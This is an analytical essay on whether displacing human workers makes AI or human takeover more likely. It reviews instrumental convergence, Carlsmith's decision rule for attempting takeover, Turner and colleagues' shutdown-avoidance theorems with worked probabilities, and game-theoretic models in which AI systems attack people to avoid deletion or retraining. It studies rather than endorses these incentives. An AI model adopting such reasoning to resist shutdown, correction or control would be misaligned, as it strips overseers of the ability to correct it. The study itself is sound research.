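# Why AI systems, or their developers, might seek control over people and their labour

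## The question, and what counts as a motive for takeover

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers have long argued that a capable AI system pursuing almost any goal would have some reason to reduce human control over it, because people can switch it off, change its goal, or use up resources it needs. That argument has little to do with work. But AI systems now do tasks that people do for wages, and may come to do most of them. This raises the further question of whether replacing workers with machines gives anyone a reason to take control of the workers who remain.

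Replacing human workers could make an attempt at takeover more likely or less likely. Whoever no longer needs other people's work has less to lose by turning on them, but also less reason to command them. This is true of AI systems, and also of a company that owns the machines or a government that can run a country with them, because each would depend less on other people.

### Terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring something about. Its final goals are what it pursues for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are what it pursues because they help with something else. If a woman takes driving lessons so that she can visit her sister, getting the licence is an instrumental goal and visiting her sister is a final one. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same instrumental goals useful, such as survival and acquiring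 resources. For example, a plumber and a burglar have different aims, but a van is useful to both.

A misaligned AI system has goals that its developers or users did not intend and would not want. Suppose a shop installs a chatbot to settle complaints, but training gave it the goal of closing them. The chatbot is misaligned even in weeks when every complaint it closes has been settled.

A takeover occurs when AI systems, or people using them, seize decisive control over a society against the will of those who held it. If people lose influence without anyone seizing control, that is not a takeover. For example, *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) mentions a world that AI makes so complex that people can no longer steer it.

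Displacement occurs when machines replace workers in paid tasks, such as when a supermarket installs self-service tills and employs fewer cashiers. This does not require a takeover, and the question is whether it makes one more likely.

### Who might want control, and what people are to them

An AI system with its own goals could have a motive for takeover, and so could the company that developed it, a few people at the top of that company, or a government. Most writing on the subject concerns the AI system. Bales notes that a group of people might use AI to seize power, then sets the case aside. That case deserves equal attention here because displacement may affect a human owner of machines well before it affects any AI system.

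To any of these agents, other people are a source of interference, a source of labour, and owners of resources. Engineers can shut an AI system down or retrain it, regulators and dissenting staff can stop a company's chief executive, and voters, judges or crowds can stop a government. AI systems depend on the labour of people who build data centres and keep the power on, companies depend on their researchers, and governments depend on their soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. People can withhold this work, which gives them leverage over those who need it. The resources are land, energy, money and computing equipment.

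Displacement directly affects labour. When a machine takes over a technician's job, her land is still as useful to whoever wants it, and she still has her vote. But displacement can weaken her power to interfere, because one way to interfere is to stop work.

### Power to do things and power over people

Arguments about AI often mix two senses of "power" that Bales distinguishes. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, which money or a versatile technology can provide. Power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. When writers on AI risk say that a system would seek power, they generally mean power-to. Instrumental convergence is also a thesis about power-to, since nearly any goal is easier to reach with more money and energy.

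AI systems could gain power without people losing any. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can her patients, who are now well. Even power over others need not harm them. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Only illegitimate power-over, which Bales calls domination, disempowers the other party by definition. An argument that goes directly from "AI systems will gain power" to "people will lose it" is therefore ambiguous about the kind of power involved, and needs extra premises.

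Bales gives some reasons why an agent that wants power-to, the ability to get things done, may also want power-over, control of people. It could use people's labour to achieve its goals, and controlling people would stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. An agent can also hurt people without directing them, by taking the resources they live on. How much it would take depends on the scope of its goals. A trading system that has to give advice on a single share within the next minute has little use for the world's farmland. One that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could use unlimited resources of any kind.

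The loss can also vary in degree. Bales imagines AI systems that take the rest of the galaxy and leave people most of the Earth. People could still build good lives there, but they would have no say in most of what civilisation became.

Bales argues that the two reasons for wanting power over people, to use their labour and to prevent their interference, hold only in a middle range of capability. A weak system cannot get such power, and a very strong one has little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger. He calls this range the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. Displacing workers pushes a system towards the upper end of the range, because it makes human labour less worth commanding. On that ground alone, displacement would make domination less attractive. But Bales adds in a footnote that a system which gets nothing of value from people has also lost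 one incentive to avoid harming them. The desire for resources, moreover, does not depend on the Goldilocks zone. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and he regards the arguments that it will as speculative.

### When takeover pays

All this concerns what an agent might gain from control. Whether it should try for control is a further matter, because the attempt may fail and the alternative may be good. Let $p$ be the chance of success as the agent judges it. Let $W$ be the value to the agent of a successful takeover, $F$ the value of a failed one, and $C$ the value of carrying on under human control. Takeover pays when

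$$pW + (1-p)F > C.$$

Subtracting $F$ from both sides leaves $p(W-F) > C-F$. Provided that the agent prefers success to failure, $W-F$ is positive, and dividing by it gives the lowest chance of success at which the agent breaks even:

$$p^* = \frac{C-F}{W-F}.$$

The attempt is worth making if the chance of success is above $p^*$; otherwise the agent does better to carry on. If $W$ is no greater than $C$, the threshold is 1 or more and no chance of success is good enough. If $F$ is no worse than $C$, the threshold is zero or less and any chance of success is enough. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes something close to the second case. In its example, a misaligned AI wants to make paperclips, but its developers will modify it or shut it down if it starts making them openly. Carrying on is then hardly better for the AI than failing, so it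 has little to lose by rebelling.

The rule condenses a framework by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), whose *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists five things that decide whether an AI system would rationally attempt takeover. The system's satisfaction with the best peaceful alternative corresponds to $C$. $W$ is its ambition, or how much it values having taken over, minus its inhibitions, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way. Its aversion to a failed attempt determines $F$, and its estimate of success is $p$.

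In a later version, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her firm's payment system and steal $10 million, with about an even chance of getting away with it. $C$ is how much she likes her job and salary. $W$ is how much she would like spending the money in another country under another name, less her distaste for lying and stealing. $F$ covers outcomes from a hack that fails unnoticed to prison. Under the rule, she should steal at even odds only if success would improve her present life by more than failure would worsen it, and many people who would enjoy $10 million do not meet that condition.

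The employee's having *some* use for the money tells us little about what they will choose, because the choice also depends on what else they could do and how easily they would succeed. Carlsmith complains that loose appeals to instrumental convergence overlook this. He says older arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that a superintelligent system could take over with near certainty and by many different routes. If so, $p$ is close to 1 and $F$ hardly matters. The system can also pick a route that violates none of its inhibitions, so it will choose takeover even if $W$ is only slightly better than $C$. He cites Nick Bostrom's imagined machine, which is told to make at least one paperclip and seizes the world to be sure that it has. Carlsmith finds the example silly, but also a useful illustration of how little Bostrom assumes the machine would give up by taking over. Someone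 who wanted both a paperclip and a week at home with their family would not spend a month conquering the world to double-check the paperclip.

The letters stand for value to the agent, which need not rise in proportion to resources. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that an AI that values resources in strict proportion to their amount, and sees an even chance of winning the universe, will hold back only if people offer it more than half the universe. An AI that would rather have $40 for certain than an even chance of $100 might settle for far less. $C$ also depends on trust. Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers a sincere offer of half of all future resources. If there is a 50% chance that people keep the promise, and the AI halves the value again because it cannot check the evidence, the offer is worth about an eighth of the total to it. That might prevent a takeover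 attempt with a 10% chance of success, but not one with a much higher chance.

The rule also assumes an agent that makes plans, carries them out, and cares about results far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. A system that only cares about fetching coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from seizing power if that takes longer. Governments and companies consist of many people who want different things, so in their case the rule applies to whichever leader or faction would attempt a takeover.

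### Where displacement enters

Displacing human workers can raise $W$. Carlsmith stresses that what counts is the value of the takeover actually on offer: a peaceful and flourishing kingdom is worth having, but it may not be after a nuclear war. If an AI system seized a country whose power grid still needed human electricians, and those electricians were dead or on strike, the grid would fail and the country would lose most of its value. Once machines can do the repairs, the country keeps its value for whoever seizes it.

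It can also raise $p$, because systems that have replaced clerks, drivers and soldiers already hold the positions from which a takeover would begin, and fewer people remain who could refuse an order. It can lower $C$ if people who have lost their work respond with heavy taxes on the machines' owners or tighter limits on the machines. But automation that made a society much richer would raise $C$, because there would be more to share with an agent that kept to the rules.

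Some of these changes would create a motive and others would only remove a deterrent. Let $G$ be what control would be worth to the agent if everyone went on working as before, and let $L$ be the value of the work it would lose by seizing control, so that $W = G - L$. The agent has a motive if $G$ is greater than $C$. The lost work $L$ is a deterrent, and so is the punishment for failure that makes $F$ low. The means are whatever determines $p$. Displacement shrinks $L$ towards zero. If $G$ was already greater than $C$, the threshold falls, and an agent that had held back may now act even though it wants nothing new. If $G$ was no greater than $C$, no fall in $L$ will make takeover worthwhile. Displacement creates a motive only if it raises $G$ above $C$ or lowers $C$ below $G$. The claim that it does so needs evidence beyond the fact that workers have become dispensable.

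An agent that itself values human control has a low $G$, and therefore a low $W$. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models the choice between takeover and cooperation, and suggests representing an aligned agent as one whose reward turns sharply negative when it runs without human oversight. Every takeover attempt in the model succeeds, so the agent's restraint does not depend on fear of failure. This restraint is also more robust than an inhibition. A system with a rule against lying may find a way to power that involves no lies, but a system that dislikes the end of human control has a reason to avoid every route to takeover. Similarly, a head of government who wants to govern by consent would be worse off after a coup, even if machines could replace the whole civil service and the army.

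## An agent that can be switched off: the formal argument for seeking power

Saklakov's aligned agent dislikes running without human oversight. But most goals that a developer might give a system, or that training might produce by accident, have nothing to do with oversight. According to a long-standing argument, a system with one of these other goals would still have a reason to resist human control.

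### The informal argument

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that capable AI systems of almost any design would have "basic drives", including drives to keep existing, to keep their goals and to acquire resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates this with a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. If someone destroyed the system, there would be fewer paperclips, so the system has a reason to prevent that. It has the same reason to stop anyone changing its goal, and to acquire more metal and energy, which it could use to make more paperclips. Much the same reasoning would apply to a system meant to cure cancer, and it does not require the system to fear death or enjoy power.

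The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into the thesis of instrumental convergence in 2012. In stating it, he also inferred that, because some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them (quoted in Thorstad, 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*).

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that even if people cannot foresee the plans of an AI system cleverer than they are, they may still be able to predict that those plans will keep it running and well supplied. They give the example of a very strong chess program. A weaker player cannot predict its next move, but can predict with great confidence that it will win.

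A reason to stay switched on falls far short of a catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the missing steps as six premises about the years up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems will make and carry out plans, and will understand what they could do with power over people.
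2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and on a large scale, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
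6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later, and described his estimate as highly unstable.

The displacement of workers enters this argument at premise 2. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that systems able to carry out complex plans on their own can substitute for human labour, which could make them enormously valuable. An employer who wants to replace a project manager needs software that makes plans and anticipates who might obstruct them, and a system would need the same abilities to seek power. The wish to replace workers therefore helps to explain why people would build dangerous systems, but not why those systems would seek control.

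Carlsmith's argument that AI systems might seek power relies on instrumental convergence. He imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its goals, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned and may do serious harm, but it is not power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers' attempts to take it off the grid. He also cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide and seek. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to seize movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because these affected who could see whom.

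Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. A system might have a bad goal but never consider plans that involve gaining power, and training might favour such systems, since developers would penalise any power-seeking they noticed. But he suspects this would be delicate to arrange, because the system would have to understand how the world works, including how power works, and still consistently overlook how useful power would be.

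### Shutdown, a left room and a right room

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument a mathematical form. It models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the states those actions lead to. A reward function gives each state a number for how well it serves the agent's goal. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

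In the paper's main example, the agent starts at a fork with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a single state that it can never leave. Another leads to a room on the left, where it passes through an entry state and then has two further states to choose from. It can stay in one of them indefinitely, but it can only visit the other and come back. The third leads to a room on the right, which also has an entry state and two further states, and there the agent can stay in either. It cannot return to the fork or to a room's entry state.

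Let $S$ be the reward for being shut down. In the left room, let $A$ be the reward in the state where the agent can stay and $B$ the reward in the state it can only visit. Let $C$ and $D$ be the rewards in the right room. Suppose the agent does not discount the future, so a reward a thousand steps away counts as much as one now. Then only its long-run average reward matters, and the fork and the entry states make no difference. Shutdown yields $S$. On the left, the agent can stay and get $A$, or alternate between the two states and get $(A+B)/2$. On the right, it gets the larger of $C$ and $D$.

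Turner and colleagues are concerned with power-to, and measure it by how well the agent could do on average over many reward functions. The power of a state $s$ is

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards under the reward function $R$, when each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate $\gamma$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for already being in $s$, because power concerns what the agent can still bring about. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent discounts less and its power approaches the average of its best long-run reward.

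Suppose each of the five rewards is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The reward from shutdown is a single draw, with an average of 1/2. The best reward available from the right room is the larger of two draws. Both draws fall below $x$ with probability $x^2$, so the larger has density $2x$ and an average of $\int_0^1 2x^2\,dx = 2/3$.

In the left room the agent can always get $(A+B)/2$ by alternating, and this averages 1/2. When $A$ is larger than $B$, staying put gains it an extra $(A-B)/2$. $A$ is larger than $B$ half the time, and the difference then averages 1/3, so staying put adds $\frac12 \times \frac12 \times \frac13 = \frac1{12}$ on average. The total is $\frac12 + \frac1{12} = \frac7{12}$. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' general formula for the left room, $\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac23+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$, when $\gamma$ is 1.

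The same draws show how often each choice is best. If $L$ is the left room's best long-run reward, left is best when $S$, $C$ and $D$ all fall below $L$. This has probability $L^3$, so left is best in a share of draws equal to the average of $L^3$. The cases where $A$ is larger than $B$ contribute $\int_0^1 a^3 \cdot a\,da = 1/5$ to that average, because $B$ falls below $a$ with probability $a$. The other cases contribute half the average of $\left(\frac{A+B}{2}\right)^3$. Since $(A+B)^3$ averages 3/2, that is $\frac12 \times \frac18 \times \frac32 = \frac{3}{32}$. Left is therefore best in $\frac15 + \frac{3}{32} = \frac{47}{160}$ of draws. Shutdown is best in one third of the remaining $\frac{113}{160}$ and the right room in two thirds, because $S$, $C$ and $D$ are each a single draw from the same range.

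| Choice | Best long-run reward | Average over draws | Share of draws in which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | $S$ | 1/2 | 23.5% |
| Left room | larger of $A$ and $(A+B)/2$ | 7/12 | 29.4% |
| Right room | larger of $C$ and $D$ | 2/3 | 47.1% |

An agent with randomly drawn goals would thus avoid shutdown about 76% of the time.

### What "most reward functions" means

Nobody knows how the goals of future AI systems will be distributed, and Turner and colleagues do not assume a uniform distribution. They start from any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. Right is better than left for "most" reward functions in the sense that, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many of these reassignments favour right as favour left.

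The proof pairs each assignment of rewards with the one made by swapping $A$ with $C$ and $B$ with $D$. If an assignment favours left, the swap moves the left-hand rewards to the right room, where the agent can stay in either state and so gets at least as much from them as before. The old right-hand rewards, now in the left room, yield no more than they did on the right. Every assignment that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right. Some assignments that favour right have partners that also favour right. For example, if $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are 2, 4, 1 and 5, right wins by 5 to 3, and after the swap it wins by 4 to 3.

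In a small case with five lasting states, including shutdown, there are 120 ways to assign them the rewards 1 to 5. Going right is best in 56 of these, going left in 30, and shutting down in 28. In the other 6, going left ties with one of the other options.

A related result covers shutdown in general. If an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and could settle permanently in any of three or more states, then for any one of those states, most relabellings favour settling in a different one. This applies equally to shutdown and to a spot in the middle of a room, but a robot can cross that spot on its way elsewhere. It can never leave shutdown, so to end up elsewhere it has to avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues apply this result to Pac-Man, in which ghosts hunt the player. They keep the game's rules of movement but drop its usual score, and find that most reward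 functions would still make it best to avoid being caught immediately.

However, the path to more power is not always the best route to a goal. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which one path leads to a position from which the agent can reach three end states, and another leads to a position from which it can reach only two of those three. With uniform draws, the first position has power 3/4 and the second has power 2/3. Yet the path to the first position is best in only a third of draws. In the other two thirds, the agent can reach its favourite end state by the second path, and going through the first position would be a detour.

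The theorems also assume an agent that always acts optimally and knows what state it is in. Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks an agent can observe only part of its situation. They state that their results do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power.

### From staying on to controlling people

The decision problem contains no people to hold the switch, want the rooms or work in them, and the agent avoids shutdown by going somewhere else. In real life somebody holds the switch, and a delivery robot might respond by hiding, copying its software to another computer, making itself too useful to switch off, or locking up its owner. All of these avoid shutdown, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the robot to lock up its owner rather than do one of the others.

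Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents, but say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power disempowers others. One agent can gain without another losing, as when a researcher cures cancer. But Tarsney thinks that gaining power comes at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and will not give way, as when an owner wants to switch her robot off and the robot has a reason to stay on.

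Benson-Tilsen and Soares get closer to a proof about resources. In their model, the world is divided into regions, and the agent has a reason to act even in regions it doesn't care about if it gets back at least as many resources as it uses. A solar panel, for example, eventually generates as much energy as went into making it. The agent will trade with others only while it gains more from trade than from taking what they have by force. It will leave people alone only if it values the state of the region they live in, and even then it may have reasons to interfere. The model doesn't specify how much the agent would lose by using force, which matters a great deal when people can fight back or stop work.

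Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting the premise. He argues that the case for catastrophe needed to establish that AI systems would try to disempower people, whereas a theorem about shutdown helps to explain why people could not easily stop a system that was already trying. He also argues that it doesn't help to say that every agent seeks power in the sense of being well placed to achieve its goals, because an agent could want to be well placed to save the whales.

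This is a fair account of what the theorem leaves out, but shutdown matters more than Thorstad allows. People control a system in large part through their ability to switch it off, so an agent that prevents this has already reduced human control, even if it doesn't seek power over anyone. Its owners will probably try to switch it off some other way, which gives it a reason to weaken them. Whether this escalates into a takeover depends on what each side can do to the other, which none of these theorems covers.

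None of them mentions work either, although the example can show where displacement would make a difference. Suppose that $B$ is the reward for running a country against the will of the people who operate its power stations. The agent can visit this state but cannot stay there, because the crews walk out and the power fails. If machines replace the crews, it can stay. The left room then offers the larger of two draws, just like the right room, and its average reward rises from 7/12 to 2/3. Each room is now best in 40% of draws, and the share in which shutdown is best falls from 23.5% to 20%. Displacement therefore makes staying on the best choice for more of the goals the agent might have, but it was already the best choice for most of them.

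### How much an agent would give up for power

Thorstad mainly objects to Bostrom's inference that agents will probably pursue power because it would help them achieve their goals. The objection resembles Carlsmith's point about the employee who could steal $10 million. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even an agent that pursues power may want only a little, as most people do. But the argument for catastrophe requires a wide range of agents to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

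Defenders of the argument can reply that Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because of values that a misaligned system might not have. Someone who cared only about stamps, and could rob a bank without risk, would have no reason not to.

Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it would hardly overthrow a government to get more. To seek power regardless of the consequences, a system would have to care far too little about people's loss of control, or care so much about something else that this loss hardly counted. He argues that the known failures of training are much less severe. One agent, rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting the keys and ignoring the chests. These were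 simple systems, and Thorstad thinks that language models understand instructions too well to make such mistakes on a large scale. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

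GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence. It shows that the model can explain what is wrong with the plan, but a system could know this and still act on a conflicting goal. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would not serve its goals by telling them. Better evidence comes from testing what models do when they have tools and something to gain.

His argument is stronger on degree, since the errors he describes fall far short of a goal for which a system would sacrifice everything else. But Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power on a large scale. If companies replace most of their staff with AI systems, they will deploy a great many, and a kind of failure that is rare in any one system could still occur somewhere.

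### Dreamland

Thorstad replaces shutdown in the example with a large network of states called Dreamland to show that the theorem proves too much. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

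The effect also appears with the uniform draws. If Dreamland has ten states with independently drawn rewards, it is best in about 76% of draws, the same share in which avoiding shutdown was best earlier.

Thorstad argues that if defenders of the theorem accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, developers could remove the danger by telling their systems about it. If defenders instead say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep and another, and would treat Dreamland no differently from shutdown, he argues that they can no longer rely on the number of states. Shutdown might count as a single state only because of how someone drew the diagram.

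Defenders should reply that the agent would recognise that Dreamland doesn't serve its goals. The number of states matters only if they differ in ways that are likely to bear on an agent's goals. An agent that wants to cure cancer, make money or win a war can't do so by counting sheep, but the world outside gives it many different ways to pursue these goals. Defenders should also accept that this reply returns to the informal argument, because it relies on a claim about what goals AI systems are likely to have, which the theorem cannot supply.

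### Relabelled rewards and trained agents

An agent acts on the rewards it has, not on relabelled versions of them, so Thorstad asks what the relabellings show about any actual system. He doubts the most natural answer, which is that a system could easily have had other rewards, so one that accepts shutdown does so by luck. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it is not luck that he isn't one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more relabellings would favour crime, but he would be no more likely to commit a crime. A system that has learned reasonably good values from reasonably good training data might be just as reliable.

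Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power under their conditions, but note that developers do not choose reward functions arbitrarily. Developers try to choose good ones, though it may be hard to find one that does not favour power in harmful ways.

In later work, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) bring the theorems closer to trained systems by dropping the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They study decision procedures ranging from optimal to random, including some in which the agent learns from its environment, and find that many are retargetable. Roughly, this means that the same procedure can lead to different outcomes if someone changes what it aims at. This addresses the objection that real agents are not optimal, but leaves open Thorstad's question of what training will make a system aim at.

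Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar address trained agents directly in their 2023 paper, "Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents". Thorstad lists it among the theorems that build on the work of Turner and colleagues. One argument for the claim in the title is that training tests a system only in some situations. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in those situations and different behaviour elsewhere. Relabelling would then apply to the rewards that training had not ruled out.

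In the example with two rooms, suppose that training has taught the agent to value shutdown at 0.8, but neither room came up in training, and its rewards there are still random draws. Both rewards in the right room fall below 0.8 with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$. In the left room, both $A$ and $(A+B)/2$ must be below 0.8 for shutdown to be best. The first condition excludes 20% of cases and the second excludes another 2%, leaving a probability of 0.78. Shutdown is therefore best in $0.64 \times 0.78$, or about half, of all draws. In the other half, the agent avoids shutdown despite having been taught to value it highly. Its developers could raise the value to 1, but then the agent would always switch itself off at the fork and never do any work.

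Thorstad could reply that the rewards in the rooms would not be random. A person who has learned not to steal from shops does not need to be taught separately not to steal from museums, and a system trained on most of what people have written may likewise carry its values into new situations. How far it does so depends on its training and cannot be determined from the counting argument.

### What power predicts when the goal is unknown

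According to Thorstad, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental divergence* (2024) that one can't predict much about an agent while assuming very little about what it wants. Such agents may tend to keep their options open, but disempowering humanity could close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that showing that AI systems will seek power in a troubling sense requires more substantial assumptions about them.

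But a system could take control of people without killing them. It could then still deal with them, and could also do things they would otherwise have prevented. And Carlsmith, for one, does make substantial assumptions, namely that the systems make plans, have faulty goals and understand how power would serve them. Given Gallow's result, his argument depends on those assumptions, which need evidence of their own.

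Gallow also suspects that the thesis may be empty. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition. Tarsney tries to give the thesis content without assuming anything about an agent's goals. On his account, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. For example, being able to load a coin before tossing it gives a gambler many lotteries to choose from instead of one.

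Suppose one position gives an agent a wider range in every direction than another. Tarsney proves that any agent that maximises its expected utility, and is not indifferent between all outcomes, will prefer the wider range. He concedes that the proof is elementary, but it implies that such an agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position. The result also covers some of Omohundro's drives. For example, an agent that survives can usually bring about whatever would have happened without it, by doing nothing, and can bring about other outcomes too.

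Real choices, however, usually open some possibilities and close others, so the ranking often fails. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first position, because it is then certain to be content, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. Which position is worth more therefore depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals is likely to choose.

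Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For any agent that maximises expected utility, no position is better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Such agents will therefore find it tempting unless they already expect a very good result without it, or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world where many powerful agents hold one another in check, pursuing power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may have little predictive value in such a world.

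If workers were displaced, an AI system would be closer to absolute power, because they could no longer block its plans by refusing to work. But rival AI systems, and people with weapons or money, might still be able to stop it. As long as they could, its position would resemble the crowded world about which the theorem predicts little.

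## Humans and AI systems as rivals or trading partners

The agent in Turner and colleagues' example only had to choose a room. When a system's owner may be about to delete it, the system and the owner each have to consider what the other will do. Game theory studies choices like these, in which one party's best move depends on another's.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein use game theory to argue that people and capable AI systems would by default try to destroy or permanently disable each other, although both would be better off at peace. To prevent this, they propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. These rights would keep the peace by making people and AI systems useful to each other, so the proposal may fail if machines make human work worthless.

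### Why both sides would attack

Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns AI systems that meet three conditions. First, their goals conflict with people's. Second, they reason strategically, predicting others' decisions and planning around them. A system that couldn't do this might not foresee that its owners would want to switch it off. Third, they are powerful enough to have some chance of escaping human control, but not so powerful that a fight would carry no risk. People can reliably control a weaker system, and the law can do little about one that could reliably overpower humanity. This range of power resembles Bales's Goldilocks zone, and Salib and Goldstein expect it to extend well above human ability.

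Under current law, an AI system is property. Its owner may copy, alter or delete it, and the police and courts would take the owner's side. A company has good reason to replace a system that shares 40% of the company's goals with one that shares 80%, because the replacement is worth much more. The existing system has good reason to resist, since it can't achieve its goal once it has been replaced. The company would get the benefit of replacing it, but anyone who might come to the company's aid would share the risk of retaliation.

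The conflict would remain even if the company kept the system running and only controlled its work. Salib and Goldstein point out that a system forced to pursue its owner's goals is almost as unable to pursue its own as one that is switched off. They think companies are almost certain to force systems to do so, because they are developing AI to replace valuable human labour. A clerk can spend her evenings and wages on her own projects, but the company owns all the time and earnings of the system that replaces her. The more valuable the system's labour, the more the owner loses when it works towards its own goals, so replacing human workers with AI gives people a stronger reason to control it.

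Salib and Goldstein simplify the situation to a two-player game in which people and AI systems can each attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, since an opponent that was only weakened could strike back. Attacks on AI systems include shutdown, retraining and total control. By this definition, companies already attack their AI systems whenever they retrain them, but the systems are too weak to respond. In the table, the first number in each cell is the AI systems' payoff and the second is people's.

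| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore them, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring people. Attacking is better in both cases, so it is their dominant strategy, meaning the best move whatever the other player does. The same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if they had ignored each other. A game like this is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each do better by informing on the other, but who both serve longer sentences if both inform than if both stay silent.

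Threatening the AI systems with punishment wouldn't deter them. They already expect people to delete them or take control of them, so they have nothing more to lose.

Salib and Goldstein invented the numbers and say that only the relationship between them matters. They assume that a successful attacker gains resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that attacking is better than defending, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. These assumptions are plausible but could be wrong. If a surprise attack did so much damage that the winner got only 2,500, each side would prefer to ignore an opponent that ignored it, and peace could last without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The table shows what happens if a surprise attack yields more than peace,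 but it isn't evidence that an attack would.

### Why a right not to be harmed would do less

An obvious remedy is to forbid people to delete AI systems or change their goals without the systems' consent, but owners could still make the systems work all day. In Salib and Goldstein's model of this rule, people can exploit AI systems or ignore them, and AI systems can attack or obey. An AI system that obeys an exploitative owner gets a payoff of 1,500, compared with zero for ignoring an attack in the model without the rule. People get 3,500 from exploiting it, down from 5,000 for attacking it. The other payoffs stay the same.

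Exploited AI systems now get more by obeying (1,500) than by attacking (1,000), and people get more by exploiting obedient systems (3,500) than by ignoring them (3,000). Neither side gains by changing its move, so there is peace. But this peace depends on people treating AI systems badly. If people left the systems alone, the systems would get more by attacking (5,000) than by keeping the peace (3,000).

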